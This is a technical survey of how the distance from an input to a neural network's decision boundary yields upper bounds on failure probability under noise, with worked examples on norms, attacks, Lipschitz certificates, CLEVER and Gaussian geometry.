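# Probability bounds on neural network compliance from distance to the decision boundary

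## Specifications, decision boundaries and the meaning of a probability guarantee

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a row of sensor readings, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output changes from one class to another. A random disturbance is less likely to push an input across that boundary if the input starts far from it. Under suitable assumptions, the distance gives an upper bound on the probability that the network violates a stated requirement on the disturbed input. Results on this subject come from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network), engineering calculations of the chance that a structure fails, the geometry of the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, software verification, and statistics.

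People want such bounds because the two obvious alternatives have limits. One is worst-case proof, which shows that no disturbance up to a given size can break the requirement. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe six image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. A leading verifier attempted 60,000 proofs on them, with 1,000 seconds for each, and 2,994 ran out of time. The worst of the six labelled 85.37% of its test images correctly, and the verifier completed a proof for 60.28% of the images and timed out on 14.33%. When a proof fails because a harmful disturbance exists, the result doesn't show how rare such disturbances are. The other alternative is to run the network many times and count failures, which works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues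 (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that it takes about ten million runs to measure a failure probability of one in 100,000 to within 10%.

### Specifications and the failure set

For each input, a classifier computes one number per class, usually called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest logit. A specification is a precise condition that the output must meet for a given input. In the verification competition, it consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in that region. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. It comes with ten properties, each of which sets limits on the positions and speeds of two aircraft and restricts the advice the networks may give within those limits.

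The failure set, E, is the set of inputs on which the network's output breaks the specification. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) represents E with a function that is zero or positive on E and negative everywhere else, so a tie between the permitted class and a rival counts as a failure. The compliance probability is the probability, over a stated source of randomness, that the output meets the specification, and the failure probability is one minus that.

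When a specification names the one permitted class, the edge of E is the classifier's own decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of this kind, built partly from questions users ask to find out whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, a small network classifies the result as positive or negative, and the specification requires "positive" for every point in a given box. A point in the box therefore violates the specification exactly when the network does not classify it as positive.

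Other specifications have no such match. One benchmark in the same competition uses networks with a single numerical output, which must stay above (or below) a chosen value. These networks have no classes and so no decision boundary, but E is still well defined. Another benchmark concerns object detection, and the network passes if at least one of its bounding boxes still picks out the right object with enough confidence, so the output can change a great deal without a failure. If a specification permits two classes out of five, crossing from one permitted class to the other is not a failure. The distance to the nearest decision boundary is therefore at most the distance to E, and a bound based on it is conservative.

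Distance to the decision boundary can also overstate safety when the requirement is that the output be correct. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate three definitions of failure that the literature had conflated. The output on the disturbed input may differ from the output on the original (prediction change), from the true class of the original (corrupted instance), or from the true class of the disturbed input (error region). All three agree if the network classifies the original correctly and the disturbance is too small to change the true class. Without the first condition, a network that gives every input the same wrong answer passes the prediction-change test perfectly, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Without the second, the true class can change while the output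 stays the same, so the input enters E without crossing a decision boundary.

So the distance to the decision boundary equals the distance to E in the fairly narrow case where the specification names one class, that class remains correct everywhere the disturbance can reach, and the network currently outputs that class.

### Distance, and how to measure length

The boundary distance, r, is the length of the smallest change to an input that reaches the boundary. *MMA Training* (2018) calls this change the "shortest successful perturbation". *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines r equivalently as the largest radius around the input within which the decision never changes.

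Length depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. If one coordinate changes by 3 and another by 4, the ℓ1 norm adds the sizes of the changes and gives 7. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(9 + 16) = 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change, 4.

The choice of norm matters much more for images than in two dimensions. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing every one of them by 8/255, a common size in robustness tests, produces a change of length about 0.03 in ℓ∞, 1.7 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1, so a boundary distance is close to meaningless unless its norm is stated.

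### A classifier small enough to do by hand

Let the input be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), with two classes, A and B, and these scores:

- score of A = 2x₁ + 3x₂
- score of B = −x₁ − x₂ + 5

Suppose the specification requires the output A at the input (1, 3). The score for A is 11 and the other score is 1, so the network complies. The score for A minus the other score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The decision boundary is the line where this difference is zero, and E is the half-plane 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 5, which contains the boundary and everything beyond it.

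At (1, 3) the difference is 10. It falls fastest in the direction opposite to (3, 4), by 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance, because the vector (3, 4) has length 5. The distance to the line is therefore r = 10/5 = 2. The nearest point on the line is (−0.2, 1.4), where both scores equal 3.8.

The general formula for a flat boundary, which Ngnawé and colleagues state, is the gap between the two scores divided by the size of the difference between their weights. The catch is that the size in the divisor uses the *dual* norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's. For the input (1, 3) this gives:

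| Norm for the distance | Divisor | Boundary distance | Boundary point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | about 1.43 | about (−0.43, 1.57) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2.5 | (1, 0.5) |

The gap of 10 between the top score and the runner-up is the score margin, which is not a distance because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores by ten makes them 110 and 10 and raises the score margin to 100. The line on which they tie does not move, every input still gets the same output, and r is still 2 because the divisor in the formula also grows tenfold. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that, for linear classifiers, the score gap is convenient to compute but can change with the scaling of the weights and lacks the geometric meaning of a distance.

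The rescaling objection is slightly artificial, since nobody rescales a network between inputs. A third class gives a more realistic example. Suppose class C has the score 2x₁ − 8x₂ + 22. At (1, 3) this equals 0, so B remains the runner-up and the score margin is still 10. A's lead over C is larger, at 11, but it shrinks much faster as the input moves toward the boundary between A and C. The weights of A and C differ by (0, 11), so the distance to that boundary is 11/11 = 1. Adding C therefore halves the boundary distance, from 2 to 1, without changing the score margin.

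Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that the score margin is measured on the network's outputs and the distance in its input space, so a larger value of one need not mean a larger value of the other. They call the distance the "margin", as *MMA Training* does, and the gap in scores the "logit margin". Readers who see "margin" elsewhere have to check which of the two is meant.

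In the two-class example, dividing the margin by the rate of 5 per unit length gives the exact distance to the boundary. In a deep network the rate varies from place to place, and the exact distance is generally intractable to compute. However, dividing the score margin by an upper bound on the rate (a Lipschitz constant) still gives a lower bound on the true distance r.

### Three probabilities that share a name

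Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts robustness research by which of four questions it tries to answer: whether a failing input exists within a given radius, how large the radius can grow before one appears, which disturbance within the radius does the most damage, and what proportion of disturbances cause a failure. The distance to the decision boundary answers the second question. Bounds derived from that distance convert it into a limit on the proportion of disturbances that cause a failure.

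For a single input and a fixed distribution of disturbances, the proportion is how often the disturbed input lands in E. Webb and colleagues proposed this quantity in place of a yes-or-no verdict, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses it, as the probability that some wrong class's score equals or exceeds the right one's. It is undefined until the distribution is specified, and it can change with the distribution even when the network and the distance stay the same. With the input (1, 3) and r = 2, independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each coordinate will practically never reach the line, while noise of standard deviation 10 will cross it nearly half the time. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, warns that probabilistic guarantees rely on assumed input distributions which may not hold in practice. One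 way to assume less is given in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, where Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) define specifications that must hold for every distribution in a set, so that nobody has to know the exact noise distribution.

A failure rate over a population treats both the input and the disturbance as random. It measures how often the network fails when an input is drawn from those the system will meet and then disturbed. Wang, Webb and Rainforth define this rate as the average of the single-input failure probabilities, where failure means giving a label that is wrong for the original input. They argue for it using the example of a network that reads medical scans. A network might withstand every small disturbance on 80% of scans but be easily fooled by ordinary equipment noise on the other 20%. They would prefer one that copes with 95% of random disturbances overall, even if far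 fewer scans are completely safe.

The population failure rate seems like the right measure for a hospital choosing between two networks, but less obviously so for a patient. The rate is 0.5% if every scan has a 0.5% chance of failure, and also if 99% of scans never fail and the remaining 1% fail half the time. Single-input probabilities distinguish the two cases.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the probability that a noisy input lands in E from the share of clean inputs that lie farther than a given distance from E. The second figure describes the population of inputs and involves no noise. If 90% of clean inputs lie farther than that distance from E, it does not follow that anything fails 10% of the time.

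Confidence differs from the others because it describes a procedure for drawing conclusions from a sample. If a network's true failure rate is q, the chance that n independent test runs all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper about estimating how many records match a query, does the same calculation for a sample with no matches. At a match rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 contains no matches about once in 23,000 attempts, so finding none is strong evidence against a rate that high. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.10 and solving for q gives an upper bound of at most 2.303/n. If 1,000 test runs all pass, we can therefore say with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.23%.

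The 90% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were higher than the bound, a sample with no failures would occur less than one time in ten. The true rate is a fixed number, so the bound is either above it or not. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 this way takes around 230,000 runs without a failure. The two-dimensional example needs no confidence level because its distance is calculated algebraically. A confidence level is needed only when a distance or rate is estimated from a finite set of cases.

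A safety document might state, "With 95% confidence, at least 98% of scans have less than a 1% chance of a wrong label under scanner noise." The 1% refers to a single scan under the noise of one kind of scanner, the 98% to a population of patients, and the 95% to the randomness in drawing the test sample. The 1% may not hold for a noisier scanner, and the 98% may not hold at a new hospital. More testing improves only the 95%, so a rise to 99% confidence does not mean the network has become safer.

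Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, find statements like this close to unreadable. One that they spell out in full begins "the probability of that the probability that the probability of misclassification". They instead report an average, the probability that a random point near a random input is labelled correctly. If the scan sentence is true, at least 98% of scans fail less than 1% of the time. Even if the other 2% always fail, the average failure rate is below 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 2.98%. The average is much easier to use, but it doesn't show that up to 2% of scans might fail every time.

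## How the distance to the boundary is measured

The boundary in the two-class example was a straight line, so one line of algebra gave the distance r. A deep network has no such formula. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function, so its boundary is made of flat pieces. An exact calculation has to show that no piece is closer than the distance it gives, and a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

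Deciding whether a ReLU network has a failing input within a given radius is NP-complete, so no algorithm is known to be fast in every case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of work on certifiable networks, points out that a complete verifier would still yield the distance r in theory. It either proves that no failing input exists within a radius or produces one, so repeated runs can narrow r down by halving the interval that contains it. Branch-and-bound verifiers can do this, but each run may be long and some never finish. In practice, people mostly approximate r, and it matters a great deal whether the approximation is too large or too small.

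### Why the bound has to come from below

A distance-based upper bound on failure probability gets smaller as the distance grows, so using a distance larger than r makes the bound too low.

In the two-class example, the input (1, 3) has r = 2. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to each coordinate moves it across the line with probability Φ(−2), or 2.3%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If r were unknown and a search found a failing point 3 units away, using 3 in place of 2 would give 0.13%, about seventeen times too low. A proved lower bound of 1 on r would give 15.9%, which is pessimistic but a valid upper bound on the failure probability.

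Let r be the distance to the boundary, and let B be a decreasing function such that the failure probability is at most B(r). If ℓ ≤ r, then B(ℓ) ≥ B(r), so the failure probability is also at most B(ℓ). If u > r, then B(u) may be smaller than the true probability, so it is not a guaranteed bound.

### Attacks give upper bounds

An attack is a program that searches for a small change to the input that alters the output. If it finds one of length u, then r ≤ u, but r could be smaller by an unknown amount. A failed search doesn't give a lower bound on r, since a better search might have succeeded.

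DeepFool is a fast attack that treats the boundary with each other class as flat, computes the distance to each boundary with the formula for linear classifiers, and moves the input to the nearest one. It repeats these steps from the new point until the output changes. Penalty methods are slower. They minimise the length of the change to the input plus a penalty that applies while the original class still scores highest, then repeat the minimisation with a different weight on the penalty.

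*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) compared attacks on four image classifiers. On a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10, DeepFool found changes with an average ℓ2 length of 0.346, using about three evaluations of the network per class. An attack called DDN reached 0.338 with 1,000 evaluations, and a penalty method reached 0.289 with about 50,000. When the shortest change found by any of the three was used for each image, the average fell to 0.283. DeepFool therefore overstated the average distance by at least 22%, and even the penalty method missed shorter changes on some images.

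Attacks are still useful for checking other methods. If somebody claims that r is at least 0.5 and an attack finds a failure at 0.4, the claim is false.

### The Lipschitz certificate

A certificate gives a proved lower bound on r. The best-known kind starts from a limit on how fast the scores can change. Let m(x) be the score of the winning class minus the score of one rival, and suppose we know a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

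|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

L is then a Lipschitz constant of m. If we change the input by δ, the lead over this rival can shrink by at most L‖δ‖:

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ is less than m(x)/L, so the rival cannot tie within that distance. Some rival must tie at the decision boundary, so the distance r is at least the smallest value of m(x)/L over all the rivals.

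For a smooth function, the smallest valid L is the largest dual norm of its gradient. If L is valid only within a distance R of the input, the certificate is the smaller of m(x)/L and R, because the scores could change at any rate outside that region.

The theorem in *Lipschitz Thinking* starts from a Lipschitz constant L for the whole list of scores, and in the ℓ2 norm it divides the margin by √2 × L. The √2 is needed because one score can rise while another falls, so their difference can change faster than the list as a whole. This factor is easy to miss, and omitting it would inflate the certified distance by 41%.

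A small ReLU network shows how the calculation works and where it loses ground. Let the two hidden units be

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and let the margin between the two classes be m = 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 6. At the input (1, 3), h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 0, so m = 6.

We can bound L by multiplying the maximum amounts by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The sums inside the hidden units stretch every vector by exactly √2, and ReLU never increases a difference. The output weights (3, 4) have length 5, so they stretch a difference by at most 5. L is therefore at most 5√2, or about 7.07, and the certificate is 6/7.07, or about 0.85.

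Where x₂ is larger than x₁, h₂ is zero and the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. The nearest point on that line to (1, 3) is (0, 2), so the true distance is √2, or about 1.41. The certificate is valid but is only 60% of the true distance, because L includes the weight of 4 on h₂, which is zero everywhere within 1.41 of the input. If we leave that unit out, the local constant is 3√2 and the certificate becomes 6/(3√2) = √2, the exact distance.

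In a deep network, such losses multiply from layer to layer. *LipNeXt*, a 2026 paper on large certifiable networks, warns that the product of the layers' constants can be a very loose bound. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so the product remains the usual fallback. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) found that earlier work had used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, a common S-shaped unit, when the exact value is 1/4. The overestimate does not invalidate a certificate, but across five sigmoid layers it would make one 4⁵ = 1,024 times smaller than necessary.

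Tighter methods exist for trained networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses the region around the input to narrow the possible slopes of the units, one layer at a time, much as we did by hand for h₂. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), such methods face an inherent trade-off between computation, tightness and scale.

A tighter Lipschitz bound L only helps if the boundary is reasonably far away, though. Brau, Piras and colleagues show an ordinary 56-layer network whose margin on a CIFAR-10 image is 10.2 but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. Any valid L for that margin must therefore be at least about 146, and no certified radius can exceed about 0.07.

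### Networks built with a known constant

The alternative is to fix the Lipschitz constant L before training. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Designers often use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. They can add a training penalty that pulls the weights towards orthogonality, compute orthogonal weights from unrestricted parameters, or use an optimiser that keeps the weights orthogonal at every step. The penalty only makes the weights approximately orthogonal, so it doesn't guarantee the bound on L.

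Once L = 1, certifying an input takes a single run of the network, and the certified distance is the margin divided by √2. Training also has to reward large margins, or the certified distances will be correct but close to zero. In the review's comparison on the same CIFAR-10 image, a network of this kind had a certified distance of about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network failed.

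The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and certifies to a given radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report these results for their largest models, with all radii in the ℓ2 norm:

| Images | Radius | Correct without disturbance | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
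| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Its two rows come from separately trained models with 2 billion parameters each. The CIFAR-10 model also learned from artificially generated images.

These radii are small. The usual test perturbation, which changes every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, is twelve times as long as the smaller radius in the table. More training data helps to a limited extent. The review reports that generated images have added up to 8% to certified accuracy, and that doubling the training set adds about 5%. It also explains that standard attention layers, which are used in the transformers behind most language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to the review, no transformer is known to have certificates at comparable radii.

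Even with L = 1, the certificate can be much smaller than r. In a two-class network, it equals r only if the margin shrinks by exactly one unit for each unit of distance on the way to the boundary. Researchers have designed *signed distance classifiers* to have this property. Most networks lose margin more slowly than the limit allows, so their certificates underestimate r.

The accuracy of the certified distance depends on the accuracy of L. The power method, a standard way to compute how much a matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified distance too large. Gram iteration approaches the answer from above, so stopping it early does not overstate the distance.

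Rounding can also make a certificate false. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier whose proofs assume exact arithmetic. On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. He then added a million to each unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but on a computer they leave large rounding errors. The network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that received a different label. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

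So rounding error is a concern mainly when an adversary supplies the weights, rather than when the network is trained in good faith. Murray's own certifier separately bounds the rounding error and still takes only milliseconds per input.

### CLEVER: estimating the constant from samples

In 2018, nobody could compute a useful L for the large image classifiers of the day. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating it instead. Their score, CLEVER, works like this for one input and one rival class:

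1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the input.
2. Compute the length of the margin's gradient at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, and the fitted position of that end is the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin at the input by the estimate, and cap the result at 5.

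The fitting step relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the maxima of large samples behave. It uses the pattern of the 500 maxima to estimate the upper limit on gradient length, even if no sample reached that limit. Weng and colleagues tested the fit statistically and rejected the reverse Weibull distribution for almost none of the images. But the test only covers sampled gradients, so it can't detect a steep region that every sample missed.

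The paper's own results show that the score was sometimes too high and may sometimes have been too low. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, the ℓ2 score exceeded the length of a successful attack for between 15% and 25% of images, depending on the rival class. For two other large networks the figure was at most 4%. The score was certainly too high for those images, and it may have been too high for others, because a successful attack can also be longer than the true distance to the boundary. On a small CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up as the rival, the average score was 0.599, while one attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262. On other networks the score was far below the length of any successful attack, which could mean either that the score was too low or that the attacks were weak.

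Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Suppose we round each pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to a fragile network. The pictures look the same and the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the output is now constant between the jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER treats these zero gradients as evidence that the output hardly changes, so it gives the network an excellent score. This is an example of gradient masking, where something hides the gradients that a method relies on.

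A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, which arguably puts it outside CLEVER's scope, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very narrow ramp. This gives the function a finite constant, and the ramps can be made narrow enough that the chance of any sample landing on one is as small as we like. He also argued that rounding inside a computer can produce the same effect by accident, with no warning to the user.

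Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intended the score for designers who can see inside the network. A designer who knows about the rounding step can compute gradients as if it left the image unchanged. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, with the runner-up class as the rival. Neither masking step raised the average score, which was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

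That answers the staircase example if the user knows the staircase is there, and Goodfellow had already allowed that an informed user might get reasonable estimates. His main point stands because the procedure doesn't prove that L is large enough. A high score could mean that the network is robust or that the samples missed something. CLEVER is reasonable for comparing networks, but it cannot support an upper bound on failure probability.

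### An approximate distance with a limit on its error

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues took a different route and asked how wrong a simple search for the boundary could be. Compute the gradient of the margin once, at the input, and move in a straight line in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. Let t be the distance at which the margin reaches zero. That point is on the boundary, so r ≤ t, as with any attack. Their theorem adds a limit on the other side:

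t/ρ < r ≤ t, for every input with r < w.

Here ρ is a number between √2 and 2, and w is the width of a zone around the boundary. The width depends on the network and on ρ. The recommended value is ρ ≈ 1.461, which balances the requirements of the proof.

The proof requires the gradient at the input to point in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point. Otherwise, the straight line will be at an angle to the shortest path. The boundary must also be nearly flat in that neighbourhood, or the line might miss the nearby part of it. Both conditions hold close enough to a smooth boundary. Farther away, the gradient may point towards some other part of the boundary, and t can be many times larger than r.

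If we knew w, the theorem would still give a lower bound on r for distant inputs. An input outside the zone is at least w from the boundary by definition, so r is always at least the smaller of t/ρ and w. But the certified distance can then never exceed w, however far the input really is from the boundary.

The width w is hard to find. The theorem assumes that the margin is infinitely differentiable, that its gradient is never zero on the boundary, and that the boundary stays within a bounded region. ReLU networks have kinks, so they break the first assumption. The paper suggests treating the real network as a rounded version of some smooth function that meets all three. The formula then guarantees a width of about 0.135 times the smallest gradient near the boundary divided by the largest second derivative. Nobody can compute those two quantities for a general network, and a smooth function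 that closely follows a ReLU network has huge second derivatives at the kinks, which pushes the guaranteed width towards zero.

So they estimated the width w from data. They took 60% of the test images and found the smallest distance at which t was more than 1.461 times the reference distance. This gave 0.59 for handwritten digits, 0.58 for traffic signs, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 for pictures of clothing. However, the reference distance was the smallest found by three attacks, and it could be larger than r. If so, the measured ratio would be too low and the estimated zone too wide.

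The next experiment suggests that this does happen. It applied four attacks to images inside the estimated zone, each limited to changes shorter than t/1.461. If the estimate of w were right, none could succeed. None succeeded on the digits or the traffic signs, but at least one did on CIFAR-10 and at least one on the clothing pictures.

These failures were rare. Inside the estimated zones, t/1.461 exceeded the reference distance for 0.12% to 0.54% of images. CLEVER's estimate exceeded it for 32% to 67%, but the comparison allowed CLEVER only 20 evaluations of the network per class, while its designers recommend 512,000. With so few evaluations, the straight-line search clearly gives the better estimate. That estimate becomes a certificate only if somebody can prove a value for w.

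The table compares the methods. The last column gives the largest networks in the experiments described above, though attacks can also be run on larger ones.

| Method | Result compared with r | Cost per input | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Never too small | From about 3 evaluations per class to about 50,000 in total | ImageNet classifiers with up to 121 layers |
| Lipschitz certificate, network built with L = 1 | Never too large in exact arithmetic | One run of the network | 2 billion parameters |
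| Lipschitz certificate with Murray's rounding limit | Never too large, rounding included | Milliseconds | Fully connected networks for small images and tabular data |
| CLEVER | Either | 512,000 gradients per rival class | ImageNet classifiers with up to 121 layers |
| Straight-line distance t | Never too small | One gradient and about 17 runs per class | 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier |
| t/1.461, capped at an estimated w | Either | The same as for t | 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier |

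## From one input's distance to its failure probability under random noise

Suppose one of these methods gives r, which is either the ℓ2 distance from an input x to the failure set E or a certified lower bound on that distance. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of the d coordinates of x gives x + σZ, where Z has d independent standard normal entries. The network fails if x + σZ lies in E.

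The distance alone gives a bound that holds for every network, but this bound is nearly always useless for images. Deriving a much smaller failure probability from the distance requires an assumption about the shape of E.

### What follows from r alone

No point of E is closer to x than r, so noise shorter than r cannot cause a failure. The failure probability is therefore at most the chance that the noise has length r or more:

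P(failure) ≤ P(σ‖Z‖ ≥ r).

The ball bound comes from counting every point outside a ball of radius r around x as a failure. The squared length of Z follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which any statistics package can evaluate. With d = 2, the bound is exp(−r²/(2σ²)).

This bound is the best possible using r alone. If E is everything outside the ball, its distance from x is r and the failure probability equals the bound. But E could also be a single point at distance r, which Gaussian noise hits with probability zero. The distance therefore gives an upper bound on the failure probability but no positive lower bound.

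### A flat boundary

Let n be the unit vector pointing from x to the nearest point of E. If the boundary is flat, E is a half-space, and the noise causes a failure exactly when its component along n is at least r. That component is σ times a weighted sum of independent standard normal numbers. The sum is itself normal, and its variance is 1 because n has length 1. So

P(failure) = Φ(−r/σ).

This half-space value is exact for a flat boundary and does not depend on the dimension d, because noise in the d − 1 directions parallel to the boundary does not change the input's distance from it.

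### An example with r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1

If a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1 and lies 0.5 from E, noise with σ = 0.1 adds easily visible grain, changing a typical value by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. If the boundary is flat, the failure probability is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million.

Each of the 3,072 numbers in the noise adds 0.01 on average to its squared length, so the total is about 30.7 and the length about 5.5. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) explains that the lengths of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors cluster in a thin ring far from zero, and here their standard deviation is only 0.07. The noise is therefore nearly always about eleven times as long as r. If E is everything outside the ball, the network complies only when the noise is shorter than 0.5, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵⁵⁰.

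So the same r and the same σ are consistent with a failure probability of 3 in 10 million and with almost certain failure. Two-dimensional intuition is misleading here, because the gap between the two cases is small when d is small:

| Numbers in the input (d) | Average noise length | Flat boundary | E is everything outside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.00003% | 0.0004% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.00003% | 0.53% |
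| 25 | 0.50 | 0.00003% | 46% |
| 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.00003% | practically 100% |

With d = 2, the ball bound is 3.7 in a million, about 13 times the half-space value, and most people could accept that. With d = 3,072, the ball bound falls to 3 in 10 million only if the noise is about twelve times weaker (σ = 0.0085).

The problem doesn't depend on any real network failing everywhere outside a small ball. Ruling out that case requires some knowledge of the decision boundary's shape, which we must assume or prove.

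### Convexity decides which way the half-space value errs

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If E is convex, Φ(−r/σ) is an upper bound on the failure probability.

To prove this, let p be the point of E nearest to x, and draw the plane through p at right angles to n. Suppose some point y of E lay on the near side of that plane. Every point p + t(y − p) with t between 0 and 1 would then also be in E. Its squared distance from x is

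r² + 2t(p − x)·(y − p) + t²‖y − p‖².

The middle term is negative because y is on the near side, and for small t it is larger in magnitude than the last term. E would then contain a point at distance less than r from x, which is impossible. So all of E lies on or beyond the plane, and the noise is at most as likely to land in E as in the half-space. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) states the same result for engineering calculations.

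The inequality reverses when the compliant set is convex. Some plane through p then has the whole compliant set on one side. The compliant set contains the open ball of radius r around x, so this plane cannot cut into the ball and must be perpendicular to n. Every point beyond the plane is in E, so the failure probability is at least Φ(−r/σ).

This second case is common. In a linear classifier, a flat boundary separates the permitted class from each rival class, and the compliant set is the region on the permitted class's side of every boundary. This region is always convex, so with three or more classes, even a linear classifier can fail with probability greater than Φ(−r/σ).

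The small ReLU network from the discussion of Lipschitz certificates is an example of the favourable case. Its margin was 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 6, where h₁ and h₂ are ReLUs of linear functions. The margin is convex because both ReLUs have positive weights, so the failure set, where the margin is at most zero, is also convex. At (1, 3) the distance was √2, so noise with σ = 0.5 causes a failure with probability at most Φ(−2.83), or 0.23%. The true probability is lower by less than one in 100,000. This argument does not cover ordinary trained networks, which mix positive and negative weights in every layer.

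### Several flat faces

When E is a union of half-spaces, the chance of landing in at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(failure) ≤ Φ(−r₁/σ) + Φ(−r₂/σ) + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the distances to the faces. In the three-class example, the input (1, 3) was 2 from the boundary with class B and 1 from the boundary with class C. With σ = 0.5 the two terms are 0.003% and 2.275%. The true failure probability is at least the larger term and at most the sum, so it is between 2.275% and 2.278%.

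The sum can stay small even with thousands of faces. Suppose the network complies only inside a cube centred on the CIFAR-10 image, with every face 0.5 away. The sum over the cube's 6,144 faces is 0.18%. The ball of radius 0.5 fits exactly inside this cube, but if the network complied only inside the ball, the failure probability would be practically 100%. Most of the cube's volume is in its corners, which reach 27.7 from the centre, and the noise nearly always stays within the cube.

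The same sum works for any union of convex sets, since each set has its own half-space bound. In principle, that covers every ReLU classifier with one permitted class. The inputs that share a pattern of active and inactive units form a convex region on which the network is linear. Within that region, the inputs on which a given rival class ties with or beats the permitted class also form a convex set. Adding Φ(−distance/σ) over every pair of a pattern and a rival class therefore gives an upper bound on the failure probability with no assumption about curvature.

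The sum can exceed 1 when there are many pieces. At five standard deviations, 3.5 million pieces are enough, and even a small network can have vastly more patterns than that. Distant pieces add very little to the sum, only about 10⁻²³ for a piece at distance 1, but a user would still have to find all the near ones.

### How much curvature is too much

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) measure the curvature of a decision boundary by fitting balls against it. For each boundary point and each side of the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary at that point and stays inside the region on that side. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius among these balls, so a flat boundary has curvature zero.

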